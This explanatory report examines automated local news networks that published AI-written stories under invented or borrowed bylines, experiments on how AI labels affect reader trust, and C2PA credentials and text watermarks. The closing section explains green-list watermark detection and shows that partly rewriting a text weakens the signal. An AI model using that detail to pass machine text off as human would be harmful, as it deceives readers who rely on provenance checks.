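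Prism disclosed more about its AI use on its websites than most newspapers do. An "AI" badge next to each author's name linked to a page explaining that the authors were AI personas. Prism also said in its disclosure that AI wrote and published the stories without human input, according to Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news*, although the parent company said people supervised its operations as a whole.

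But the author profiles contradicted the badge. Prism credited a story about measles among Arizona farmworkers to "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", one of about 40 invented reporters. A reader who missed the badge would think a doctor had written the health advice, and one who noticed it would still wonder why an AI article was credited to a doctor. When Horne asked why Prism gave AI articles false authors at all, Koren pointed to the badge.

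### Old news during a flood

Prism's social media accounts don't seem to have carried the badge. This mattered in Gallup, New Mexico, where the daily newspaper had closed in February 2026. Prism McKinley County had about 7,400 Facebook followers there, more than any other Prism site in the state. In late July, while the city was dealing with severe floods, the site published a story about a woman who had drowned the year before. Residents thought the new floods had killed her, according to Lohmann (2026) in *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding*.

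The same month, Prism ran a story about two women robbed and beaten at a Walmart. Further down, the article gave the date as March 3, 2020. The Facebook post got about 250 shares and dozens of comments, most of them worried about security at the store. An AI notice on the website would have done little for people who reacted to the post without opening the article. They needed the date in the headline and an AI notice in the post itself.

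Two researchers think thin source material caused these errors. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, who had followed Prism's growth around the country, said its Gallup site seemed to rely largely on Facebook posts, whereas elsewhere Prism usually had other newsrooms' reporting to rewrite. Zachary Metzger, who directs Northwestern University's research on local news, told Straight Arrow News that a model with little source material will pull in old events without detecting that they are old. Automated news may be least reliable in the places its promoters most want to serve. Some of those places have less local reporting than Gallup, which still has a weekly paper and which Metzger doesn't count as a news desert.

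Gallup's police department warned residents on Facebook to use verified sources. Prism then published an article titled "Gallup officials warn AI news is spreading flood misinformation" without mentioning that the officials meant Prism.

The most serious mistake was in Michigan. IPR had interviewed a parent whose teenage child was attacked at a residential facility. IPR withheld the child's name, but Prism's version included it. Howard suspects that the software found the name in public records, but nobody outside the company knows. Prism removed the name after IPR complained, but published no correction or explanation.

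Koren defended Prism by saying that every business makes mistakes and that Prism corrects them when it learns of them. He argued that a company built around AI can turn each correction into a permanent improvement to the system. That is an advantage over a newsroom where each new reporter has to learn the same lesson, but it depends on somebody reporting the mistake. In this case, a journalist at a rival outlet reported it. Koren did not explain how Prism found errors by itself. According to Spin Class, Prism published hundreds of articles a day. If the number was 400, each of the four employees would have had to check 100 a day, or about one every five minutes for an entire eight-hour day.

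Prism claimed hundreds of thousands of visitors in its press release, but Koren told Spin Class that most of the sites had very little traffic and many had virtually no readers, because Google hadn't yet added them to its search index. Both statements could be true if a few sites like the one in Gallup had nearly all the readers.

### Sites with the names of real newspapers

Prism had to find readers for sites whose names nobody knew. A newspaper's old web address already has readers, and years of links from other sites help it rank higher in search results.

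The Philadelphia news site Billy Penn spent months watching several websites with old local names, including the Northeast Times, the South Philly Review and centraljersey.com. Centraljersey.com has hosted several New Jersey papers, including The Princeton Packet, which dates from 1786. In *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026) found at least three journalists whose author pages on centraljersey.com carried stories they hadn't written and photos of other people.

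Steven Bassin, a former sports reporter, had left almost four years earlier, but his name was on a new story about the footballer Lionel Messi. Andrew Martins had not written for the New Jersey papers since 2018, but his latest byline was on a July 2026 story about a stock market fall. Ken Downey Jr., who now works for the public broadcaster WHYY, found a fairly accurate biography of himself next to a picture of a stranger in similar glasses. The Messi and stock market stories had little to do with central New Jersey. They covered subjects that people everywhere search for, which would make sense if the site was meant to attract search traffic more than local readers.

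Billy Penn said only that the sites may be using AI. The evidence for the false bylines is much stronger than the evidence for AI use, since Bassin, Martins and Downey know what they wrote. Kennedy adds that the reporters found AI sites copying Billy Penn's wording almost exactly.

A false byline does more harm than a missing label because it gives readers a real person to trust and, if the story is wrong, to blame. Martins was looking for work when he found his name on a story he hadn't written. Most of his real articles had disappeared from the site, so an employer who searched for him there would have found the misattributed story but not the work that won him four state press awards.

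A similar site had appeared in Oregon soon after the Ashland Daily Tidings closed in 2023. It used the newspaper's name and listed eight reporters, including Joe Minihane, a British travel writer who had never worked for the paper. We Got This Covered's *Zombie bots are reporting the news in one Southern Oregon town* recounts that the public broadcaster OPB exposed the site after it had operated for months. The Ashland site invented its reporters' connection to the newspaper, whereas the New Jersey reporters really had worked for the papers, so their bylines are harder for a reader to doubt. Looking up Bassin's career, for example, would confirm that he had covered sports there.

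A real newspaper's name can stay valuable even if its site publishes little. After Philadelphia Weekly stopped printing in 2022, its website continued under Paradise Media, a Puerto Rico company. Axios' *Philadelphia Weekly lives on as a "zombie" site* (2023) reported that some sites like it rarely post anything new and earn advertising money from nostalgia and search traffic.

### What readers can see

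The table lists what readers would see on several automated sites, roughly from the clearest notice to the most misleading one.

| Site | What readers see |
|---|---|
| Daily News papers with no editor | "Automated edition: this paper has no local editor yet" |
| Prism News (closed) | An invented reporter with an "AI" badge that links to an explanation |
| Hoodline | An "AI Assisted" icon on the article |
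| Lexington-Concord Courier | A "Staff" byline, with AI mentioned only on the About page |
| South Florida Standard (closed) | Invented reporters with photos and biographies |
| centraljersey.com | Real reporters who had left, some with other people's photos |

Daily News, which sells tools for one-person newsrooms, started in October 2026. Its founder, Paul Allen, also co-founded the genealogy company Ancestry.com. An editor pays at least $299 a month for software that writes articles, posts clips on social media and asks local businesses for advertising, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News*. Most of the material comes from Citizen Portal, another of Allen's companies, which collects transcripts of public meetings. By December there were 45 papers, 11 of them labeled "Automated edition".

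The label is unusually useful because readers can learn from it that nobody local is responsible for the paper. The other 34 papers have a human editor, but Daily News lets editors make as few decisions as they like, and readers can't tell whether an editor rewrites every story or never looks at them. Articles on the San Jose paper, for example, carry no personal bylines, only credits such as "business desk". Some papers give all or part of an editor's name at the bottom of the site, as in "Edited by Jimmy", but a first name alone is little help to a reader who wants to complain.

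The fees also give editors a reason to do little. Once subscriptions have covered the minimum monthly fee, Daily News takes half of any further revenue. At a hypothetical subscription price of $5 a month, an editor would need 60 subscribers to cover the fee and about 460 to earn $1,000 a month. Running several papers is an obvious way to earn more. Omar Billawala, a part-time lawyer, runs three, in San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland, and spends four to six hours a day on them, or at most two hours per city if he splits the time evenly.

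Hoodline, a national network of local sites, has disclosed its use of AI in at least two ways. In 2024, CNN's *A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles* described a tiny "AI" badge beside made-up names such as Sarah Kim. A May 2026 Hoodline article had an "AI Assisted" icon instead. Hoodline's *Sacramento Bee Reporters Stage Byline Revolt Over McClatchy AI Tool* (2026) covered a protest by journalists who objected to software rewriting their work, and was built from other outlets' reporting.

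Hoodline's "AI Assisted" icon is as vague as the note in Cleveland, but its text named Columbia Journalism Review, TheWrap and CapRadio as the sources of its quotes, so doubtful readers could check the originals. PatchAM similarly links to the outlets it draws on, even when they charge for access. The links also help readers spot its typical mistake, including news from another town with the same name. Patch's chief executive, Warren St. John, said people write to complain about "the wrong Springfield" several times a week.

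The Lexington-Concord Courier belongs to Surround Sound Media, which runs 175 outlets with 12 employees. Software writes the Courier's articles, but the byline credits "Staff", and a reader who arrives from a search engine has no reason to visit the About page, where they would learn this. Scales found several cases in which the Courier picked up stories that her outlet had reported first.

A site can disclose AI use without accepting responsibility for the results. What Works' *The triumph of hope over experience* (2025) quotes a disclaimer that AI generated the text, that the site did not guarantee its accuracy, and that readers relied on it at their own risk. Such a notice warns readers properly, but it doesn't identify anyone who will take responsibility for mistakes, which is the other purpose of disclosure.

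Good Daily published newsletters, which let it avoid bylines almost entirely. In January 2025, Nieman Lab reported that one man, Matthew Henderson, was using software to produce them for 355 American towns and cities under names such as Good Day Fort Collins. The local names suggested local publishers, and a subscriber in one town would have had little reason to look for the others.

Some newsrooms use the same technology but don't publish its output. In Maine, the AI startup Civic Sunlight gives reporters at the Midcoast Villager, a regional weekly, summaries of public meetings in towns the paper has never had the staff to cover. Reporters use the summaries as tips and can "dive further" into them, as one told Columbia Journalism Review. If a summary mixes up two council members, the reporter has a chance to catch the error before publication.

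NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, has tried to count the sites that hide their AI use. It lists a site as an unreliable AI-generated news site if AI produces a substantial part of the content, there is strong evidence that people don't oversee it properly, an ordinary reader could assume that humans wrote it, and the site doesn't clearly disclose that AI produced it. NewsGuard had found 1,271 such sites in 16 languages by May 2025, and the number has probably risen a good deal since. The count isn't limited to local news or to the United States.

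Because of the last condition, the list includes only AI sites that don't disclose their use of AI. A site could get off the list by adding a clear notice, without correcting any of its articles. Prism's badges might have kept it off the list even while it was publishing a story about an old drowning for readers in Gallup.

### Why some sites shut down

Three automated news sites or networks closed in 2026 soon after journalists investigated them. Nota, a company that sells AI tools to publishers, had opened 11 local news sites in September 2025 to serve places with little news coverage. In spring 2026, Axios Richmond asked about copied content on the site for Henrico County, Virginia. The founder of the Henrico Citizen, a local news outlet, had pointed out several examples. Nota shut down the network as the questions grew into a wider plagiarism scandal, according to Axios' *AI local news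 network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026). Fu (2026), in *An AI company set out to fix news deserts*, reported dozens of copied quotes, phrases and photos, and readers could not have learned from an AI label whose work these were.

The South Florida Standard went offline after reporters began looking into it. Prism's sites went down "for maintenance" on August 13, a month after Howard's investigation and just as Horne was finishing her second article. Four days later, a message said the company had "completed our initial experiment" and suspended all activity (Spin Class, *I Try to Assume Stupidity Instead of Malice*, 2026). Howard and Horne confirmed in *Prism News disappears into thin air* (2026) that the whole network had closed. Prism may have shut down because of the publicity or because it was running out of money, but the message doesn't show which.

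Nota, Prism and the South Florida Standard's operators all had something to lose, since Nota had clients including the Boston Globe, Prism had investors, and the Standard's operators wanted a buyer. An operator with no clients and no public name has less to lose, and centraljersey.com was still publishing under Bassin's name the week Billy Penn's article appeared.

New sites are also easy to make. PetaPixel notes that a $10 web address and a prompt are enough to start one. Horne asked Mahadevan how long he would need to build a network the size of Prism's, and he guessed "maybe a day?"

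Google's spam policies could stop many of these sites. Since March 2024 they have barred publishers from mass-producing pages mainly to rise in search results, whether a person or a machine writes them. They also bar buying an expired web address and filling it with worthless content to exploit its old reputation, a description that closely fits the revived newspapers. Google can lower a site that breaks the rules in its search results or remove it from them.

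There is little sign that these rules closed any of the sites described here. Koren said Google hadn't indexed many Prism sites "yet", which suggests a delay rather than a penalty. Automated stories can also rank very well. When Robinson (2025), in *Here's how Michigan newsrooms are using AI*, searched for a Detroit woman known for scolding her city council, the first result was an AI story from Citizen Portal. That story may not have broken any rule, since few newsrooms would have written about her remarks. A search engine would have to distinguish it from a useless rewrite of someone else's article, and the two can look very similar.

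Advertisers often don't know which sites they are paying, because automated exchanges place their ads across thousands of websites. In June 2023 NewsGuard found ads for 141 major brands on AI-generated sites, most of them placed through Google. An advertiser can block a site it knows about, but the operator can replace that site for $10. A boycott would work better against Patch, where national sponsors are easier to identify, but Patch is also one of the more open publishers.

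Copyright law is a weak defence against rewriting because it protects an author's wording and not the facts. Leibowitz would have had a simple complaint if Prism had copied his paragraphs, but it took his findings instead. David Hoppe, a media lawyer, still thought Prism was legally vulnerable. He told Spin Class that Koren's explanation could hurt the company more than admitting to copying, because Koren had described using other people's content to compete for the same readers and advertising. Hoppe compared it to a case in which Thomson Reuters defeated a legal research startup's claim of fair use. He also saw grounds for a privacy claim over the teenager's name. Neither of Horne's articles reports that anyone sued.

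Trademark law might help companies whose names Prism borrowed. KPMG told Horne it had no commercial relationship with Prism and hadn't known about the publication for KPMG employees, but a large firm may not consider a tiny startup worth suing. In New Jersey, if the current operator bought the newspapers' names along with the web address, it may use them freely, so the reporters' best complaint is about the use of their own names. To sue Prism, a small newsroom would have had to pay for a case against a company in Tel Aviv, and the Michigan site would probably have been offline before the first hearing.

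## Experiments on how readers respond to AI labels

Prism News labeled its invented reporters as AI, but most of its sites had too few visitors to show whether the label discouraged readers. Experiments are a better test because researchers can show people the same article with and without a label. In most experiments, a label made people trust the article or its publisher slightly less. Very few have measured whether people then stop reading or paying.

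### A short notice and a long one

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people around a research campus for *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* and had each read twelve short news articles over three sessions. ChatGPT had produced every article from a published story, either by making very small changes or by writing a largely new text. Nobody saw a notice about AI use in the first session. In the other two, one group saw a one-line notice above each article and the other saw a full paragraph.

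On the largely new texts, the short notice read, "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The paragraph listed what the tool had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an email address for reporting errors.

The researchers measured stated trust by asking participants to rate how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, for a total score out of 15. They also measured behavior by recording whether participants spent a token to see which published story an article came from, and whether they chose to subscribe to the fictional outlet at the end of each session.

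| | No notice | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Chose to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line notice made little difference to trust or subscriptions. The paragraph lowered trust only in lifestyle articles, and scores for political articles hardly changed. Its effect on subscriptions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). For the largely new texts alone, subscriptions fell to 22%, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.046).

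The groups were very small. The researchers dropped six participants who had missed or skipped a notice they were instructed to read. The published percentages imply that 18 of the remaining 34 saw the paragraph, so the 22% is four people. Two more subscribers would have raised it to 33%.

The order of the sessions is another problem because everyone began without a notice, so boredom or a wish to use up tokens could explain some of the later changes. Eight people said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article. Comparing the short notice with the paragraph-long one avoids this problem, but the longer notice also described more AI use. On lightly changed articles, the short notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the longer one listed structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have disliked the additional AI use more than the length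 of the notice.

More source checks don't necessarily mean less trust. In interviews, 22 participants said they had checked a source because the topic interested them, and 19 mentioned trust. A notice that prompts readers to look at the original story is arguably useful, regardless of how it affects their trust in the publisher.

### The trust penalty in larger experiments

Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, tested labels on 1,483 Americans. Each read one AI-generated article about the film "Barbie", a summit of world leaders or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Some saw a label above the article explaining that the outlet had used AI, and some saw a list of the news reports the article was based on.

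People who saw no AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and people who saw one rated it at 5.5. This gap is small compared with the standard deviation of about 2.3, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The label had no detectable effect on how accurate or fair people thought the article was, so the outlet's use of AI, rather than the article's content, seems to have lowered their trust.

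The penalty was largest among people who already trusted the news and those who knew most about how journalists work. People who distrusted the news barely reacted. This is awkward for a local newspaper, because the people most likely to trust it are probably also the most likely to pay for it. The outlet in the experiment was fictional, though, and readers may be more forgiving of a paper they know.

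Toff and Simon recruited volunteers from an online panel who were younger and better educated than the public. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025). They showed everyone an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of the sample, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

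The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It reduced interest in the policy slightly and had no measurable effect on support for it. The label came at the end of the article, as the note does in Cleveland, so people reacted to it after reading the article.

Half the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in newsrooms. The label was less damaging among them, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Their figures imply a penalty of roughly 0.08 points among people who read the explanation and 0.24 among those who didn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal.

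If the researchers who ran the British experiment are right, the penalty for AI labels should shrink as people get used to AI. In mid-2024, when they ran it, about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. In the United States, the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025). The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) describes people adapting to AI's rapid spread through everyday life. But people can also come to dislike AI as they become more familiar with it, and nobody has yet repeated the British experiment to see whether the penalty has changed.

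A label can also mislead people about how much the software did. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headline labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Participants assumed AI had done the whole job. A reporter who used AI to turn her notes into a draft could therefore lose credit for her own reporting.

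A newspaper probably can't avoid losing readers' trust by explaining that a rule forced it to disclose its use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

### What people say and what they do

Most of these experiments recorded only readers' opinions, which may not predict what readers will do. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and tracked what its readers did. They made some readers more aware of how convincing AI fakes can be. Those readers' trust in news, including Süddeutsche Zeitung, fell by 0.1 standard deviations, but their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5%. After five months, subscriber retention was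 1.1% higher, which cut the rate of cancellations by about a third.

The experiment did not test labels. Readers who learn that fakes are common elsewhere have a reason to keep a reliable newspaper, but they may have a reason to leave if they learn that their own newspaper uses AI. The experiment does show, however, that a publisher can't calculate its lost revenue from a fall in stated trust.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers measured | Main result |
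|---|---|---|---|
| Prajod and colleagues | 34 | Stated trust, source checks, mock subscriptions | Long notice lowered subscriptions from 50% to 28% |
| Toff and Simon | 1,483 | Stated trust | Label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 out of 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 | Stated accuracy, interest and policy support | Label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale |
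| Altay and Gilardi | 4,976 | Stated accuracy and willingness to share | Label lowered both, even for true headlines |
| Campante and colleagues | Süddeutsche Zeitung readers | Stated trust, real visits and subscriptions | Warning about fakes lowered trust but raised visits |

Only the smallest of the label experiments measured anything like a purchase, and its participants spent no money. A trial registered as *AI in the Newsroom* may provide better evidence. It randomly assigns readers of a regional newspaper to articles by journalists, by language models or by both, then records clicks and what readers do after clicking. The trial is due to run until August 2027. To measure what a newspaper loses by labeling articles, researchers would also have to vary whether readers know who wrote them.

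### Why people want labels that lower their trust

Surveys find strong support for labels. According to Search Engine Journal's *Pew*, 76% of the 5,023 American adults in Pew's June 2025 survey said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a text, picture or video, but only 12% felt confident that they could. More than 80% of the participants in Toff and Simon's experiment wanted news organizations to disclose AI use, including those whose trust the label had lowered.

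Readers want AI labels and are also uneasy about AI-made news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. *What the public wants* reports that only 12% of people in those countries were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people. About one in five said they saw AI labels on news every day.

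These answers are consistent with the experiments. Readers can want to know that a model wrote an article so that they can trust it less, just as a shopper may want the sugar content printed on a cereal box and then not buy the cereal because of it. The sugar label helps the shopper even though the company loses a sale. Publishers who hoped that disclosing their use of AI would earn them extra trust were treating the label as a way to promote themselves.

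Some loss of trust is also justified, because AI-generated articles in the national audit were about eight times as likely to contain errors as human-written ones.

An AI label describes a whole category of articles, but the reader has to judge one of them. In their headline experiment, Altay and Gilardi found that people rated labeled items lower whether they were true or false. Lin and Zhang tested AI labels on social media posts about science with 433 people and found that the labels made correct information less credible and false information more credible. That is a single experiment, and it did not use local news. Still, a reader clearly can't tell from a label alone which AI-written story has the wrong figure in it, and needs something to check the story against.

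### Longer notices, source lists and human review

Trusting News, a nonprofit that helps newsrooms earn their audiences' trust, tested more detailed notices in two experiments with Toff. The first, reported in Trusting News' *New research*, had 3,995 participants. Some saw a label that disclosed only the use of AI. Others also learned how the outlet had used it, then that a person had reviewed the work, then why the outlet had chosen to use AI. People's confidence in the outlet rose with each addition.

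The American result seems to contradict Prajod and colleagues, who found that the long notice did worse. It deserves more weight on stated trust because the sample was about a hundred times larger. The two experiments also used different short notices as baselines. The American baseline, "AI was used", is so vague that almost any detail would help, whereas the one-line notices in the smaller experiment already explained roughly what the tool had done. Readers may want one sentence about how a newspaper used AI but get little from another four.

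Even the most detailed American notice did not make up for the confidence lost by disclosing AI use. Confidence was highest among people who saw no label and people who saw one reading "No AI used". The second label was false, because the researchers had drafted all four stories with the help of generative AI. Readers who saw it were at least as confident as those who saw an honest explanation, which is a good reason not to rely on publishers to check their own labels.

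Explaining human review has been shown to help only as part of that longer notice. Participants in the campus experiment said they valued the promise that an editor had approved the article, yet those who saw the notice containing that promise subscribed at the lowest rate. Neither experiment tested whether readers could tell a real review from a nominal one. Readers who saw the Baltimore Sun's faulty AI articles, which also promised staff review, may be less reassured by another such promise.

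There is better evidence for listing sources. In Toff and Simon's experiment, a source list removed most of the loss of trust caused by the AI label. Readers can also check the links, and a list is harder to fake than a sentence about editorial standards. It suits articles that a model has assembled from published reports. For a school board story drafted from a reporter's notes, the equivalent would be a link to the recording of the meeting and the names of the people the reporter interviewed. None of these experiments tested that version.

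In the campus experiment, 22 participants preferred the paragraph and 11 preferred the one-line notice. Eight of those 11 suggested something like a short label that opens into a longer one. The second Trusting News experiment, with 2,008 people, tested labels that showed their text only when the reader moved a cursor over them. On average, 44% of people noticed these labels, compared with more than 80% for notices at the bottom of the article or in a sidebar.

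Trusting News suggests that a notice readers have to click on may be a "happy medium" that attracts less unwanted attention. This advice is risky because a label that protects trust because fewer people see it also discloses less, and a publisher that judged labels by trust alone would end up choosing the least visible one. A better design would show the main fact in plain sight, such as "AI drafted this story from the reporter's notes", and put the rest behind a link.

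The nonprofit also asked readers of ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland about labels on real stories. After seeing a label, 42% said they were less likely to trust the story and 30% said they were more likely. People chose whether to answer, so those with strong feelings about AI are probably overrepresented. Still, an average drop in trust hides a sizeable group who say disclosure makes them more likely to trust a story.

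### What happens to articles with no label

When a newspaper labels some articles, readers may conclude that people wrote all the others. Psychologists found a similar "implied truth effect" in fact-checking, where warnings on some headlines made the unmarked ones more believable. The effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Explaining the labels in a newspaper's AI policy may therefore do little to stop readers from assuming that people wrote the unlabelled articles.

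Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested how labeling some AI images affects belief in both labeled and unlabeled pictures. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. In the groups that saw labels, three of the AI pictures had one. A label lowered people's belief that the event had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. For pictures without labels, belief rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

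The rise was clear for real photographs but smaller for unlabelled AI pictures, where the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. The experiment was too small to settle whether this difference is real, but if it is, labels mostly helped people believe true things, which is little cause for concern. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two much larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, which also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In those experiments, labels reduced belief in posts even when their claims were true.

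Both studies used posts with pictures, so the effect on newspaper text is still a guess. It is plausible because readers have fewer clues in text than in a picture whose hands or lettering look wrong. Current labelling gives them very little reason to feel reassured about unlabelled articles. If 3.5% of the AI articles in the national audit carried a disclosure, removing them would lower the AI share of the remaining articles from 9.1% to about 8.8%.

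A newspaper could avoid the problem by labelling its human-written articles too. In the earlier research on fact-checking, a "verified" label on some true headlines removed the undeserved boost for unmarked ones. The weakness of this remedy, as the false "No AI used" label in the Trusting News experiment shows, is that readers would believe such a label whether or not anyone had checked it.

### When hiding AI use pays

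A small model shows how the trust penalty affects a publisher's decision. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a label costs $2 per article in lost readers, as in the earlier page-view example, and exposure of an unlabelled AI article costs $50,000 in cancelled subscriptions and staff time. A publisher who cares only about money will hide AI use when

chance of exposure × cost of exposure < cost of the label.

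| Chance that outsiders expose an article | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of the label | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.50 | $2 | Hide |
| 1 in 25,000 | $2 | $2 | No difference |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 | $2 | Label |

Scandals over undisclosed machine-written text are rare, which makes hiding its use attractive to publishers. If the chance of exposure rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the added risk alone would lead a publisher to disclose it.

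A cheaper label would do the same. If a one-line notice at the foot of an article cost 10 cents, labelling would be worth the money whenever the chance of exposure was above 1 in 500,000. The campus experiment gives some reason to think that short notices are cheap, but its results can't be converted into dollars.

The harm to a newspaper when readers discover undisclosed AI use is just as hard to estimate. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* asked people to imagine learning afterwards that AI had written a news article they had found informative. In response, 56% said they would like the article less, 36% said their view would not change and 7% said they would like it more. But people were guessing about their own reactions, and liking an article less is a much milder reaction than cancelling a subscription.

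The model treats each article separately, but one exposure can discredit everything a newspaper has published. Labeling 100,000 AI articles at $2 each would cost a chain $200,000. If the worst that could happen were a single $50,000 scandal, the chain would do better to hide its AI use even if exposure were certain. In practice, a scandal would probably do more damage if more articles were hidden, so the $50,000 should grow with their number.

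A label removes only the charge of concealment. A labelled article with an invented quote can still embarrass the paper and harm the person misquoted, so the model's further assumption that a label removes the risk of a scandal is wrong.

How much trust a newspaper loses by labelling its AI articles may depend on what other publishers do. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues told people that AI had written some Airbnb hosts' profiles, though humans had written them all. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A newspaper that labels its AI articles while its rivals hide theirs creates such a mixture and may lose the most trust. The loss might shrink if every paper labelled, but no single paper can bring that about.

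The model includes only the publisher's revenue and costs. If a reader misses a hearing because an AI article gave the wrong date, the publisher's calculation leaves out her loss unless she finds out and complains.

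## Content credentials and watermarks for news text

Publishers would have more reason to disclose AI use if outsiders could easily check an article for it. Content credentials and watermarks might help. A content credential is a signed record of where a file came from and how people changed it. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company puts in a model's output so that software can recognize the output later. Both suit photographs better than news articles, which pass between several people as plain text.

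### How a content credential works

Most content credentials follow C2PA, a standard named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A newspaper could use it to sign a photograph of a school board meeting, for example.

1. The paper's software computes a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the whole file. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash.
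2. The software writes a record, called a manifest, with the hash, the photo's origin and the edits the paper made.
3. The software signs the record with a secret key that only the newspaper has. A certificate from an outside company ties the newspaper's name to a matching public key.
4. A reader's software uses the public key to check the signature, then computes the hash again. If someone has changed the photo or the record since the newspaper signed it, one of these checks fails.

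The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, calls such records tamper-evident. People can still alter the file, but they can't hide that they did so.

The reader's software also has to decide whether to trust the certificate, since anyone can create a key and claim to be the BBC. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of publishers whose certificates it has verified. The publishers it names are all broadcasters or news agencies: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, WDR and Deutsche Welle in Germany, Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, NTB in Norway and RTÉ in Ireland. A listed organization has a certificate but may not sign everything it publishes.

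France Télévisions was the first news provider to routinely sign its daily output, according to IPTC's *FranceTV sign news broadcasts using C2PA*. It publishes signed versions of its 1 p.m. and 8 p.m. news programs. It says a small "CR" logo appears on or near the picture if the viewer's video player supports C2PA.

### Signing an article instead of a picture

Until recently, a plain-text article could not hold such a record, so a publisher had to store it separately. C2PA's guidance for version 2.2 of the standard gave text as an example of a format with this limitation.

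The standard now covers plain text, using a method described in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026). Unicode, the system that gives every character on a computer a number, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can convert each byte of the record into one invisible character and insert these characters in the article. Version 2.4 of the standard has two further methods, one for structured text files and one for web pages, according to a software library's documentation, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

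The library's developers say the invisible characters survive copying and pasting. That helps if someone copies the whole article, but a reader who shares only two paragraphs may leave the record behind. Even if the record is included, its hash won't match the excerpt. On a web page, the record can sit in the page's code, which isn't copied with the text.

Ordinary newsroom work also makes it hard to keep content credentials attached to text. A reporter types a story in one program, an editor pastes it into another, and a paper that buys the story cuts it to fit the page. After each change, software that supports the C2PA standard has to sign the text again. Several people handle photographs too, but camera makers and photo-editing programs already use the standard.

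A camera can digitally sign a photo as it takes it. Text has no equivalent moment of capture, because a paragraph that a reporter typed and one that she pasted from a chatbot consist of the same kind of characters. Someone has to tell the software where the words came from, and a reporter who would leave off a disclosure label could leave out that information too.

The signature therefore proves who published an article, not who wrote it. If the Chicago Sun-Times had signed its summer supplement, readers' software would have confirmed that the list of invented books came from the Sun-Times and that nobody had altered it since. A signature would have been more useful against the sites that used the names of old newspapers, if readers had known to expect one.

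Credentials can also endanger sources. Masnick, writing for Techdirt, quotes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs C2PA-enabled software. She later wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. If the software has written her details into the file, the leak could identify her even though she never used AI. A newspaper can protect her by removing the credentials, but then it loses the evidence of where the footage came from.

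### The green-list test

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it needs no attached record. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known version. Before the model picks each word, software uses a secret key to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list" and makes those words slightly more likely. The list keeps changing, so readers don't notice a preference for particular words. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green words.

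A person who has never seen the lists will use green words only as often as chance predicts. The standard score, which appears for example in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of words or word pieces, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation.

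In a 400-word article with γ = 0.5, chance alone would give about 200 green words, with a standard deviation of 10. If the article has 240, z is 4. If an editor then rewrites the second half herself, the first 200 words still contain about 120 green ones, but her 200 contain only about 100. The total falls to 220 and z to 2.

| Article | Green words | z | Chance that a human-written text scores as high |
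|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words, unedited | 240 | 4 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 400 words, half rewritten | 220 | 2 | About 1 in 40 |
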